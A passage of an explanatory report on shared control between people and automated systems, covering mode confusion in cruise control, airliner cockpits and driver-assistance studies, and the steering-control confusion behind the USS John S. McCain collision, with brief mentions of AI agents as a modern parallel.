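# Shared control between people and automated systems: how operators can know what a system is set to do, what it will not do, and who has control

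## What must an operator know about how a system is set up?

In shared control, a person and an automated system both act on the same task, at once or in turn. Airline pilots share the flying with an autopilot, ships' officers share the steering, and drivers with cruise control share the work of holding a speed. Software developers now do something similar with AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions of their own, such as editing files and running commands. The operator is the person who supervises or works with the system and can intervene. To intervene well, the operator has to know how the system is set up at that moment. Operators sometimes get this wrong, often partly because of the system's design.

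### A forgotten cruise control

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a drive that Degani made one rainy night. Traffic was moving at about 40 miles per hour, so he set the cruise control to 40. A few minutes later the rain stopped and the traffic sped up. He pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and by then he had forgotten about the cruise control. The car had no light to show that it was engaged. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill, and ended in a curve into a busy intersection. He knew the ramp and planned to take his foot off the pedal and coast. The car slowed as he expected until it dropped just below 40, and then the cruise control accelerated it. Degani lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

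Nothing had broken. Andre and Degani sort this car's speed control into five states. The cruise control can be off. It can be on with no speed set, in which case the driver controls the speed. It can be active, holding the set speed while the driver's foot is idle. If the driver then presses the accelerator, the system stays engaged but the driver controls the speed until the car slows to the set speed and the system takes over again. If the driver brakes instead, the system disengages but keeps the set speed in memory for the "resume" button. In four of these states, a driver could truthfully say that the cruise control is on, but it controls the speed in only one of them.

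Each of the five is a mode, a state in which the system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Lifting the foot from the accelerator lets the car coast to a crawl in one mode but ends in a burst of acceleration in another. Configuration is a wider term for everything currently set that determines what the system will do. Here that means the mode and the stored speed of 40 miles per hour, and in other systems it also includes permissions, software version and active restrictions. The stored speed mattered as much as the mode because it determined where on the ramp the car would accelerate.

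An override is an action by which a person or a system takes over some or all of the other's control. A driver can override cruise control by pressing the brake or the accelerator, and determines the speed while pressing either pedal. Cruise control resumes by itself when the driver releases the accelerator, but after braking, the driver has to reactivate it.

The remaining term, operating limits, means the conditions outside which a system is not designed to work or will not respond. Toyota's *Cruise control*, a page from an owner's manual, gives typical examples. The driver cannot set a speed below about 20 miles per hour, and the system cancels itself if the car falls roughly 10 miles per hour below the set speed. Toyota also tells drivers not to use it on sharp bends, on slippery roads or on steep descents, where the car may exceed the set speed.

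Cars have improved since Degani's drive. Toyota's display now has a distinct indication for a car that is exceeding its set speed, the state he had forgotten. But the terms are still inconsistent, for example when cruise control is switched on and holding no speed. Mazda's *Cruise Control* describes the system as activated, with a white indicator light. Nissan's manual for the 2025 Leaf calls it both "ON" and "standby", with a grey indicator. Toyota's table describes what is apparently the same state, a white indicator with no speed shown, as "Cruise control being OFF". Mazda warns drivers not to leave the system like this, because someone could engage it by accidentally pressing a button. The setting also persists after the ignition is switched off, so a driver may start the car in a configuration that somebody else left.

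### The operator's questions

Pilots who described incidents with cockpit automation tended to phrase them as questions. The questions listed in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), which extends a list by the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, include "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" An operator has about five basic questions about how a system is configured, and each requires different information to answer.

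To know what the system is doing, an operator must know its current mode and targets. Watching its behaviour is an unreliable way to find these out, because a car moving steadily at 40 looks the same whether the driver or a computer is controlling its speed.

To predict what a system will do next, an operator needs to know its rules as well as its current state. Andre and Degani list three requirements: an accurate model of the machine's states and the transitions between them, a view of the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. They add that the operator should be able to read the state from a display and should not have to remember past actions. Degani's car did not meet this last condition. The switches sat in the same position whether the cruise control had no speed set or was engaged and overridden, so a driver who had forgotten his earlier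 actions could not tell which of two things would happen when he lifted his foot. Even a perfect understanding of the machine would not have helped him. Training, a common response to such incidents, has the same limit, because it teaches the rules but leaves the current state hidden.

An operator must also know what the system will not do. This is harder to show on a display, because a system near its limits can behave just as it does far inside them. The system enforces some limits itself. Toyota's cruise control, for example, cancels below about 20 miles per hour whether or not the driver knows the rule. Other limits depend entirely on the driver's knowledge. Nothing in Toyota's instructions suggests that the system switches itself off when the road becomes winding.

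An operator must know who or what controls each task, because a single answer for the whole vehicle is usually wrong. Degani was steering throughout. On the highway he also controlled the speed, but only until the car slowed to 40. A light labeled "driver" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the important fact that his control of the speed would end at 40.

The operator needs to know what each available action does in the present mode. Andre and Degani give the example of a universal remote control. Someone watching a film on a video recorder gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens, because the remote is still in the mode that controls the recorder and the sound comes from the television. The remote has no display and its buttons do not stay down, so the user has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

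Designers add modes because they give operators more ways to do a job, and one set of buttons can serve them all. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods explain that this flexibility requires the operator to know more about how the system works and to keep track of which mode is active and what the automation is doing in it.

### Supervising and sharing

Engineers call the work of the person in charge of such a system supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it as an arrangement in which people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer exercises continuous control. The name comes from an analogy with a manager whose staff turn general directions into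 detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result, then repeats the cycle. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open", overriding the automatic closing.

Supervisors see the process and act on it through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor may therefore not know whether the computer is correcting its own actions as results come in or carrying out detailed commands without checking their effect. The two can look alike to the supervisor, but only a computer that corrects itself will respond to a disturbance.

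*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) found little consensus on how to define shared control. A narrow definition, followed in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019), covers only a person and a system working on a single task through a single input, such as a steering wheel that both turn. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) likewise ties the term to continuous physical interaction, in which each party feels the other's forces. Robotics researchers also speak of traded control, in which the robot takes over and does part of the task by itself for a while (*Natural Gradient Shared Control*, 2020). A broad definition that includes taking turns suits this report better, because in either case operators need to know how the system is set up and who has control. This is arguably harder to know when control alternates, since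 an operator sharing a steering wheel can at least feel the system pushing.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators tend to need to know more as a system takes over more of a task. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate the role, but still leaves the operator to do whatever the designer cannot think how to automate. The operator must still monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

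Taking over requires physical skills, which deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, but after a period of only monitoring, the same operator may make it oscillate around the target, as an inexperienced one does, and will be taking over when something is already wrong. Taking over also requires knowledge of the current state of the process, which takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and decisions about it, which were more useful than the raw readings. An operator who has to step in quickly has none of these and can act only on minimal information.

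Monitoring an automatic system is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is not working. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge says the human monitor has "an impossible task" if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

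Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* describes a physical version of the same loss. When paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms, where they could no longer sense the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on, and knew only what the instruments showed.

Bainbridge recommends that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria they can understand, and decide at a rate they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Drawing on earlier work by Enstrom and Rouse, she adds that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise they have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what. She sees no use in an informed operator when a failure unfolds within a few seconds. She argues that such failures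 need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

Bainbridge's brief paper argues from other people's studies, and some of its premises carry over to new settings better than others. A driver using cruise control still steers, so the half-hour limit on watching a source of information that barely changes does not apply directly. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series, applies the argument to office workers who monitor AI agents. This seems fair on at least one point, since an agent can change files faster than its user can read the changes. Bainbridge does establish that the work left to the operator poses several separate problems. Good information about the system's state helps with some of them, but not with the loss of manual skill.

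### Transparency about what?

Calls for automated systems to be "transparent" conflate three requests. The first is for transparency about configuration, meaning what the system is currently set to do and what it is barred from doing. The second is for the reasons behind a single decision, usually called explanation. The third is for an account of how the system was built, including its components, its data and the tests it went through.

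Suppose an AI agent stops before deleting a folder. Its user may want to know whether the current permission mode, the setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking, forbids deletions. This is a question about configuration. The user could also ask why the agent thought the folder was unnecessary, which is about its reasons, or what its developer trained it on, which is about how it was built. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. An explanation of why his car accelerated and a full engineering history of the cruise control would not have helped Degani unless he also knew, before lifting his foot, that the system was engaged at 40.

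Transparency about configuration partly overlaps with explanation, because the answer to the pilot's question "Why did it do this?" is often the name of a mode. It is also close to an older use of the word "transparency". In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy wrote of users who can "see through" to the workings of a system, so that they perceive the situation correctly. They noted conflicting evidence on whether seeing more makes people trust a system more, and did not assume that it does. They wanted trust to become more appropriate, which means less trust in a bad system.

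### Terms for what goes wrong

A mental model is an operator's understanding of how a system works, which the operator uses to predict what it will do. Lee and Seppelt describe it as working knowledge of the system's dynamics, its structure and the causal relations between its parts. A driver who thinks that pressing the accelerator cancels the cruise control has a faulty mental model, and can drive for years without noticing the mistake.

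Situation awareness is knowing what is happening now and where it is heading. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes the usual three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting them into the near future. A pilot who has only read the altitude and heading is at the lowest level. Mode awareness is knowing which mode the automation is in, what that mode does and what the system will do next. A person can have one without the other. Degani had anticipated the slope of the ramp, the curve and the intersection, but he was not aware of the mode.

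Mode confusion means that the operator is wrong about which mode is active or how that mode behaves. It can last a long time without consequences, as it did on the highway. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode, such as lifting the foot at the top of the ramp. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* argues that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that treats the same input differently in different modes, so it is neither simply human error nor a machine failure.

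An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. The jolt at just under 40 miles per hour was one. Andre and Degani complained that the phrase was common and ill defined. It differs from the other terms because it describes the moment of discovery rather than the cause. Woods and Sarter found that airline crews generally discovered these surprises from the aircraft's behavior, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from the displays of the automation's state. By then, crews may have little time to recover.

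According to Woods and Sarter, the potential for surprises is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing and will do is weak. Degani's car met the first and third conditions, because it accelerated without a new command and gave no sign beforehand that it would. His understanding of cruise control need not have had gaps, since on his and Andre's analysis even a complete mental model would not have let him predict what the car would do. The cockpits in which researchers studied pilots' mode confusion had far more modes than a cruise control, and all three conditions often held there at once.

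## How do people lose track of the mode a system is in?

Degani's cruise control had five modes, while an airliner's flight management system offers at least five ways just to change altitude. The system is a computer that holds the planned route and can fly the aircraft along it. Pilots type the route, with its speeds and altitudes, into a keyboard unit with a small screen. For quicker changes, they use the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons where they dial in a single target, such as a heading, and press the button for the mode that will reach it. The names of the active modes appear on a separate display, which also shows the aircraft's attitude.

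Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report three studies of pilots using this system on the Boeing 737-300. They started from a survey by Wiener, in which about 55 per cent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft said that the automation still surprised them. To find out what the surprises were, they asked 887 pilots at one airline for detailed accounts and received 135 replies. They also watched ten crews in training for the 737-300, then tested 20 pilots in a simulator on the problems that had come up. The counts of replies below indicate what kinds of trouble occur but are a weaker guide to how often, since pilots who had run into trouble may have been more likely to reply.

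### Many modes, few controls

Designers add functions faster than they add buttons. Andre and Degani give the examples of fax machines that gained copying and printing, and answering machines that went from one mailbox to three.

Having many modes does not confuse pilots who can ignore most of them. Sarter and Woods found that pilots largely did this, learning to use a small set well and leaving the rest alone. Fourteen replies concerned features that pilots rarely used and did not understand, but did not consider critical. Ten more described an overwhelming choice of methods for a single task. Relying on a small set causes trouble when circumstances force a pilot to go outside it, or when two pilots with different habits fly together and each has to check entries that follow a strategy he does not use.

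Experience affects which mode pilots choose. When a simulated flight required pilots to join a radio bearing at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose the quick method on the panel, while five of the six newly trained pilots chose to program the route computer, which takes more typing and keeps the pilot's head down. Sarter and Woods conclude that newcomers tend to use the highest level of automation whatever the context, but their figures do not support this. For both altitude changes they compared, all or nearly all the newcomers chose the simpler panel mode. The figures would fit better with newcomers having a fixed habit for each kind of task.

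### One input, several meanings

Modes do more harm when they give the same input different effects. In one type of airliner, pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same small display, and the active mode determines which one the number sets. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute and a descent at 2.5 degrees look almost the same on the display. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses roughly 600 feet per minute, so a pilot who enters that angle while in vertical speed mode would descend about four times as fast as intended.

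In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) tested whether 12 airline pilots would notice an aircraft descending in the wrong mode. On one simulated approach, an experimenter deliberately triggered the vertical speed mode in place of the intended one, and the aircraft sank quickly below its glide path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had deviated significantly. The experiment did not measure how often pilots select the wrong mode, but it gives little reason to rely on them to catch the mistake from the aircraft's behaviour.

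A software version can have the same effect as a mode. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline used three slightly different versions of the flight management software, and 54 replies described entries that the computer rejected as a result. The rejected entry was usually a crossing restriction, an altitude the aircraft must observe at a given point. A format that worked in one aircraft produced the message "Invalid Entry" in another, with no hint of the right format. This often happened under time pressure, and in some cases it contributed to an altitude violation.

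### Modes that change without a command

Engineers call a mode change indirect when the operator did not directly command it. A condition such as speed may trigger the change, or the operator may trigger it by changing some other setting. In Andre and Degani's analysis of the cruise control, the driver's actions directly cause every transition except the return to the set speed, which is the transition that surprised Degani.

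Pilots described 28 surprises of this kind. Most involved the vertical speed mode, in which the aircraft holds a rate of climb or descent the pilot has chosen. If that rate is too steep for the aircraft to keep a safe airspeed, the system switches by itself to another mode, which protects the airspeed and lets the rate vary. The rate can then change dramatically even though nobody has touched anything. In the simulator study, 11 of the 20 pilots, including all six newly trained ones, could not say what would happen if they selected an excessive rate of climb.

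The 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore involved a mode change triggered by adjusting another setting. In the A320's "open descent" mode, the engines go to idle, the aircraft holds its speed by lowering the nose, and the system ignores altitude limits that the crew programmed earlier. A pilot can activate the mode by dialling a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob, or by pulling the speed knob while the aircraft is in "expedite" mode. Dialling a lower altitude also activates it, without any pull, if the aircraft is levelling off within 200 feet of its target altitude. According to Sarter and Woods, this third route contributed to the crash. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

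### The right mode and the wrong behaviour

An operator can read the mode correctly and still be wrong about what the system will do. One crew had set the flight management system to begin the descent automatically. The autopilot, automatic throttles and vertical navigation mode were all engaged when the aircraft reached the displayed starting point, but it stayed level. This happened because air traffic control had earlier told the crew to stop climbing at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

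A milder version of this problem occurred in the simulator study. Pilots have to set a lower altitude on the panel before engaging the automatic approach mode, or the aircraft stays at its current altitude. Eight of the 20 pilots skipped this step and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. A label naming the active mode could not have corrected them, because they were in the mode they wanted but had missed the altitude setting it needs to descend.

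The stale cruise altitude also shows how a setting can stay in effect after the reason for it has passed. Nine replies described a similar problem. During the cruise, a crew enters a new, lower speed on the computer's cruise page, but the descent page keeps the old one, so the aircraft speeds up when the descent begins.

A whole mode can persist in the same way. One crew was in approach mode and had already captured the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway when air traffic control told them to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. They pressed the altitude hold and heading buttons, but neither mode would engage, and they eventually switched off all the automatic flight systems. These pilots knew which mode they were in but did not know how to leave it. Only three of the 20 pilots in the simulator could name all three effective ways of leaving approach mode at that stage,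 and seven could name none. The report gives inconsistent figures for how many proposed a method that would not have worked, with seven in its results and 14 in its discussion.

### What twenty pilots could not predict

The simulator study gives the best view of gaps in pilots' mental models. Of the 20 volunteers, 14 were experienced, with an average of about 1,000 hours in aircraft with computerised cockpits, and six were about to finish their training on the 737-300. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a trainer without motion. An instructor acted as second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded the pilot's actions. The researchers questioned the pilots during quiet phases of the flight. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern.

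The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how he would abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle drives the levers towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the throttle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. When the researchers asked about this step directly, three of the 16 saw their mistake and two suggested holding the levers back by hand. Of the four who answered correctly, one thought he was just following standard procedure and did not know what the step was for.

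The researchers also asked which mode indications would appear during the take-off run. Five pilots named both important indications, 12 named only one, and three could not name any. Five pilots knew the altitude at which the go-around mode, used to break off a landing, becomes available.

On the final approach, the observer cut the signal that guides the aircraft's descent. The corresponding indications vanished from the display in front of the pilots, and some took several minutes to notice. Just over half knew what the loss would do at that height, and 15 per cent knew how the effect would differ below 1,500 feet. (These percentages fit 13 pilots rather than 20, so apparently not everyone faced this failure.)

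Sarter and Woods report that 15 per cent of the pilots knew how the automatic throttle behaves during take-off but did not apply this to the aborted take-off, a problem that psychologists call inert knowledge. Others were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Such gaps can easily survive because the situations that would expose them are rare, pilots can usually work around them with a familiar method, and displays that show little of what the automation is doing give pilots few chances to correct themselves.

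The study was limited to volunteers and one type of aircraft, and a single observer took notes without video. Many of its questions also test knowledge more than awareness. A pilot who cannot say when the go-around mode becomes available has a gap in his mental model, but he has not yet lost track of the mode. The pilots also only described an aborted take-off. If they had performed one, some might have felt the levers push forward and reacted in time, though Sarter and Woods doubt it.

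### From a slip to a failure to keep track

Early research on mode errors dealt with word processors and similar devices, which respond only to user input. Forgetting the mode did no harm until the user pressed a key, so the error was always an action, and psychologists classed it as a slip. The result usually appeared at once, and the user could undo it.

Sarter and Woods argue that this account no longer fits a machine that keeps acting on its own. A flight management system works through a long series of targets and changes modes on the way, sometimes because it has reached a target and sometimes to keep the aircraft safe. A pilot can therefore lose track of the mode without making any input, and go wrong by failing to step in. A mistaken setting may have no visible effect until much later, and a second pilot may have changed something in the meantime. Because keeping track of the machine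 becomes a task in itself, Sarter and Woods moved from speaking of mode error to speaking of mode awareness.

The 28 reports of uncommanded changes support them, as does the trouble pilots had in predicting mode indications. But the older kind of error still occurs. Eleven times in the simulator, a pilot entered a new target and forgot to engage the mode that would act on it. Nine of these cases came from the newly trained group. As with a word processor, the entry had no effect until someone pressed the right button. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were treating the computer like a colleague, who would understand that being told a new altitude meant flying to it. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the keyboard and the mode buttons are on different panels. The Bangalore crash involved both kinds of error, since the pilot's own input triggered the change and the crew then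 failed to notice it.

### Drivers with two kinds of automation

Car drivers now face the same problem with far less training. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, under certain conditions, the driver may stop watching until the system signals them to take over. A car that offers both levels may behave almost identically in each, although the driver's duties are very different.

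Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, studied 16 drivers on a highway near Gothenburg. The test car had a working Level 2 system, and a second driver, hidden from the participant in the back seat, simulated Level 3 by taking over the driving. All the participants were used to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, and received instructions on both systems before setting off. The drive lasted about 45 minutes, and Level 3 was available for roughly eight minutes in each direction. Halfway through, the researchers switched between two versions of the display.

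Novakazi and colleagues filmed the drivers' hands and the display, asked the drivers to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards. They recorded mode confusion whenever a driver's words or actions suggested that he was wrong about which mode was active. They found 25 cases, in eight of the 16 drivers. Some drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2, which is the more dangerous mistake because the system depends on their supervision. Others kept their hands on the wheel and went on supervising in Level 3. The researchers do not say how many cases there were of each kind. They also did not ask drivers at set moments which mode was active, so the study does not measure how often drivers would have named the wrong one. Drivers who were wrong but did not show it in their words or actions would not have been counted.

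Earlier studies also found errors in both directions. Novakazi and colleagues cite work by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers of Level 2 cars believed the automation was on when it was off, and other cases in which drivers believed it was off when it was on. The first mistake can leave nobody driving, a problem covered in the next section.

Holding the wheel in Level 3 is rather weak evidence of confusion. One participant considered himself "responsible 100% of the time", even in Level 3, and another said that he was legally responsible for everything he did in his car. Drivers who think this may well hold the wheel even when they know which mode is active. Letting go in Level 2 is better evidence, though one driver who let go complained that it was unclear when the car would help and when the driver should be in control. That sounds more like uncertainty than a firm false belief.

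The researchers had designed one of the two displays to be clearer, but 15 of the 25 cases occurred with that display. There were too few drivers to prove that it made the problem worse, but it evidently did not solve it. Novakazi and colleagues attribute 24 of the cases to misunderstanding what each system was for, and conclude that drivers' preconceptions cause many errors whatever the display. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the same researchers identified the errors and assigned each a single main cause, and they tested only two displays. Drivers may also have misunderstood what the systems were for because they had to do two very different jobs in quick succession behind the same wheel.

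### When "mode confusion" is only a label

"Mode confusion" is an easy explanation for an accident in which the crew's actions didn't fit the system's mode, but it requires separate evidence of what the crew believed. They may have known the mode and misjudged their height, or they may have been busy with something else. An investigator who knows only the mode and the crew's actions can't tell which of these happened, and calling it "mode confusion" only restates the mismatch.

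This objection partly applies to the account of Bangalore. The crew very probably missed the change of mode, since they discovered their situation only at the end. To explain why they missed it, Sarter and Woods write that the pilot "must not have been aware" that he was within 200 feet of the target altitude. This may be right, but Sarter and Woods infer it from what he did. They are themselves wary of the term "situation awareness", which they regard as a label for several different mental activities. They would rather study those activities than look for an agreed definition.

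An independent measurement has to establish what the operator believes without relying on how things turned out. Asking people to rate their own awareness works poorly, because those who misread a situation often accept this only after watching a replay of their actions alongside what was really happening. Endsley developed a technique in which the researcher stops the simulator at a random moment, blanks the displays, questions the pilot about the situation and scores the answers against the facts. However, the pilot learns from each question what he should have been thinking about. Sarter and Woods prefer to build in events to which an aware pilot would visibly respond, such as the loss of the descent signal. This does not disturb the task, but a pilot may notice something without reacting, so they also interview him afterwards.

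An operator asked to predict what the system will do has to answer before the outcome is known, and a wrong answer reveals the error that would lead him to misjudge the system later. If the researchers in Gothenburg had asked drivers, "What will the car do if you let go of the wheel now?", they could have distinguished cautious drivers from confused ones.

Eye tracking could help explain why pilots miss a wrong mode, as ten of 12 did in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment. They may never have looked at the indication, or they may have looked and drawn the wrong conclusion. A record of their gaze could distinguish these two failures, which would need different remedies, but it could not show that a pilot had understood what he saw. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilots who took minutes to notice the missing descent signal were looking straight at the display where it should have been.

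Even an accurate measurement of confusion does not show that the confusion caused an accident. Sixteen of 20 pilots omitted a vital step in the aborted take-off. If one of them had later run off a runway, investigators could have correctly identified the same gap in his knowledge, but they would also have found it in most of the pilots who had never had an accident. They would still need to show that a pilot who knew the mode would have acted differently, and in time to prevent the accident.

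## Why do people mistake who is in control, and how should control change hands?

An operator may understand a system's modes and still be wrong about who is controlling it. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten American sailors and injured 48. The destroyer's steering was working throughout, but it was controlled from a different station from the one where the helmsman sat, and the crew believed it had failed. The US Naval Safety Command bulletin *Shipboard Steering Casualties* attributes the turn to confusion about "who had control of what".

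### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

The McCain had received a touch-screen steering and propulsion system about a year earlier. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, lists five stations from which the crew could steer. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, stood side by side on the bridge. The helmsman usually handled both steering and throttles, but in difficult waters the lee helmsman took over the throttles.

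In the system's normal, computer-assisted mode, two sailors had to press buttons to acknowledge a transfer of steering from one station to another, according to Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporters who examined the collision for ProPublica. In backup manual mode, any station could take control by itself. The designers allowed this so that, if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere in the ship could take over without waiting for a response.

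The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, preferred the backup mode because it was simpler. The system had raised more than 60 steering faults that month, and although most were quickly fixed, he no longer trusted it. Two other captains had agreed with him that its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. At about 04:36 he ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual. According to Miller and colleagues, neither he nor the Navy clearly understood that this mode lacked a safeguard.

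At 05:19 Sanchez noticed that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to hold course and speed at once. Bordeaux had steered the ship alone only six times before. Sanchez ordered the lee helmsman to take the throttles while Bordeaux kept the wheel. The crew had not discussed the change beforehand, and Bordeaux could remember making it only once or twice before.

Transferring throttle control took two steps, one for each propeller shaft. A third sailor, the boatswain's mate, had transferred the port (left) shaft when steering control transferred too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributes the steering transfer to an unintentional action by someone on the watch. According to the board's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, the command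 probably came from the lee helm. All three sailors denied touching anything that could have transferred the steering, and nobody has established which press caused the transfer.

Bordeaux had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to counter the current. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* explains that the transfer returned the rudder to the centre, so the ship began to drift left. Bordeaux turned the wheel, got no response and called out a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do.

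The steering mode also changed from backup manual to computer-assisted at 05:20:39, the moment the steering moved, according to the NTSB's full report as quoted in the trade magazine Professional Mariner. The officer in charge of the bridge did not know this. The first step in the emergency procedure was to press a large red button that would have returned the steering to the helm. Soule reports in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog post on the NTSB's analysis, that the officer told Bordeaux to skip this step because she thought the ship was already in backup manual. Bordeaux had also left the button alone because he believed it sent the steering to the emergency station at the stern. The NTSB found that pressing it at that point would have restored control and probably avoided the collision.

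Meanwhile, the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The throttles had been linked while the helmsman controlled both, so that moving one moved the other, but the transfer had separated them. The lee helmsman therefore slowed only the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship harder to the left. The lee helmsman recalled ticking the box that links the throttles, but the Navy and the NTSB both concluded that the throttles had stayed separate. Sanchez was looking at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero degrees and could not understand why his ship was turning.

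At 05:23:01 the stern station took the steering. The bridge took it back within seconds, and the stern had it again by 05:23:27. Miller and colleagues write that the bridge got it back when a sailor there pressed the red button, believing this would help send control to the stern, but Professional Mariner reports that nobody on the bridge ever pressed it. During these exchanges the rudder swung hard left. According to Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History*, the stern station was already set to 33 degrees left when it took over, and the sailor there did not know. The Singapore report instead describes a steering test to that angle. On either account, a change of control meant to save the ship turned it further towards the tanker. The crew got the rudder over to the right less than a minute before the tanker struck at 05:23:58.

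### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed three contributing factors: the crew lost awareness of the situation, did not follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering, and were operating in backup manual mode, which allowed one station to take control of the steering unilaterally. The board separately found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

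There is strong evidence that the crew were poorly trained. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the system had received at most an hour of instruction. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate had come from a ship that didn't have the system. As Soule notes, sailors could qualify for these posts on the McCain without demonstrating a transfer of control, and the ship's written procedures did not explain how to make one. The crew were also exhausted. Professional Mariner reports that the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all the night before.

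The design and the crew's tiredness explain only part of the confusion, though. Both stations displayed the name of the station that had the steering, in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary print. The shaft speeds were on many displays, and NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could read them from almost anywhere on the bridge. Yet the crew did not notice the mismatch for more than a minute. The most likely explanation is that they were looking for a broken rudder. After months of steering alarms, a breakdown was plausible, and people who think the steering has failed have little reason to check which station has control.

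The board's seven recommendations to the Navy included the following:

- Keep destroyers with this system in computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency.
- Write procedures for moving steering and thrust between all the bridge stations.
- Describe in the technical manuals how to link and unlink the throttles.
- Make sailors demonstrate that they can transfer control before they qualify.
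- Apply a recognised design standard when modernising such controls.

The other two recommendations concerned radio use and rest. The recommendation on steering modes restores the check that would have stopped the accidental transfer, so it does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake. The rest of the listed recommendations make a crew more likely to transfer control correctly or recognise when a transfer has gone wrong.

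ProPublica doubted that training could ever have been enough. For *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, its reporters and a 3D modeller rebuilt the two stations from manuals and photographs, and found it easy to miss which station was steering. The reporters already knew the accident's outcome, and they did not test their judgement on trained sailors. The Navy decided to fit physical throttles and simpler touch screens. It also instructed every captain using the system to split steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had ordered. His order was a sound way to share the work, but he gave it in heavy traffic, in a mode without the two-person check, to a crew who had barely practised it.

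### When a pilot and an autopilot work against each other

On the McCain, the person who had control of the steering did not know they had it. Two Airbus accidents happened because a pilot and an autopilot were both controlling the aircraft's pitch at the same time and neither gave up control.

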